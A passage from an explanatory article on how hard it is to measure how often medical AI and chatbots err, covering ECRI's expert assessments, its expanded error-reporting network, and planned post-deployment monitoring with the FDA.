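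But one dangerous answer doesn't show how often chatbots give such answers or how often people follow them. To estimate that, ECRI would need to know how many questions people ask and have some record of what happened next. Experts mostly hear about the cases that went wrong, and they may remember a dramatic failure better than hundreds of uneventful uses. Surveying more experts doesn't necessarily help. They can disagree widely, as the dental clinicians did in their FMEA, or they can agree because they have all read the same papers and news stories.

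ECRI (2026) announced in August that it was expanding its Problem Reporting Network to capture and investigate AI errors, and it called for more data on errors in patient care. Such reports could reveal new kinds of failure but, like MAUDE reports, would not show how often failures occur.

Tracking how AI devices perform after hospitals start using them might fill part of that gap. In November, ECRI said it would work with the FDA to do this, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help develop the method. Marcus Schabacker, its chief executive, urged hospitals buying these devices to decide how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take a device offline.
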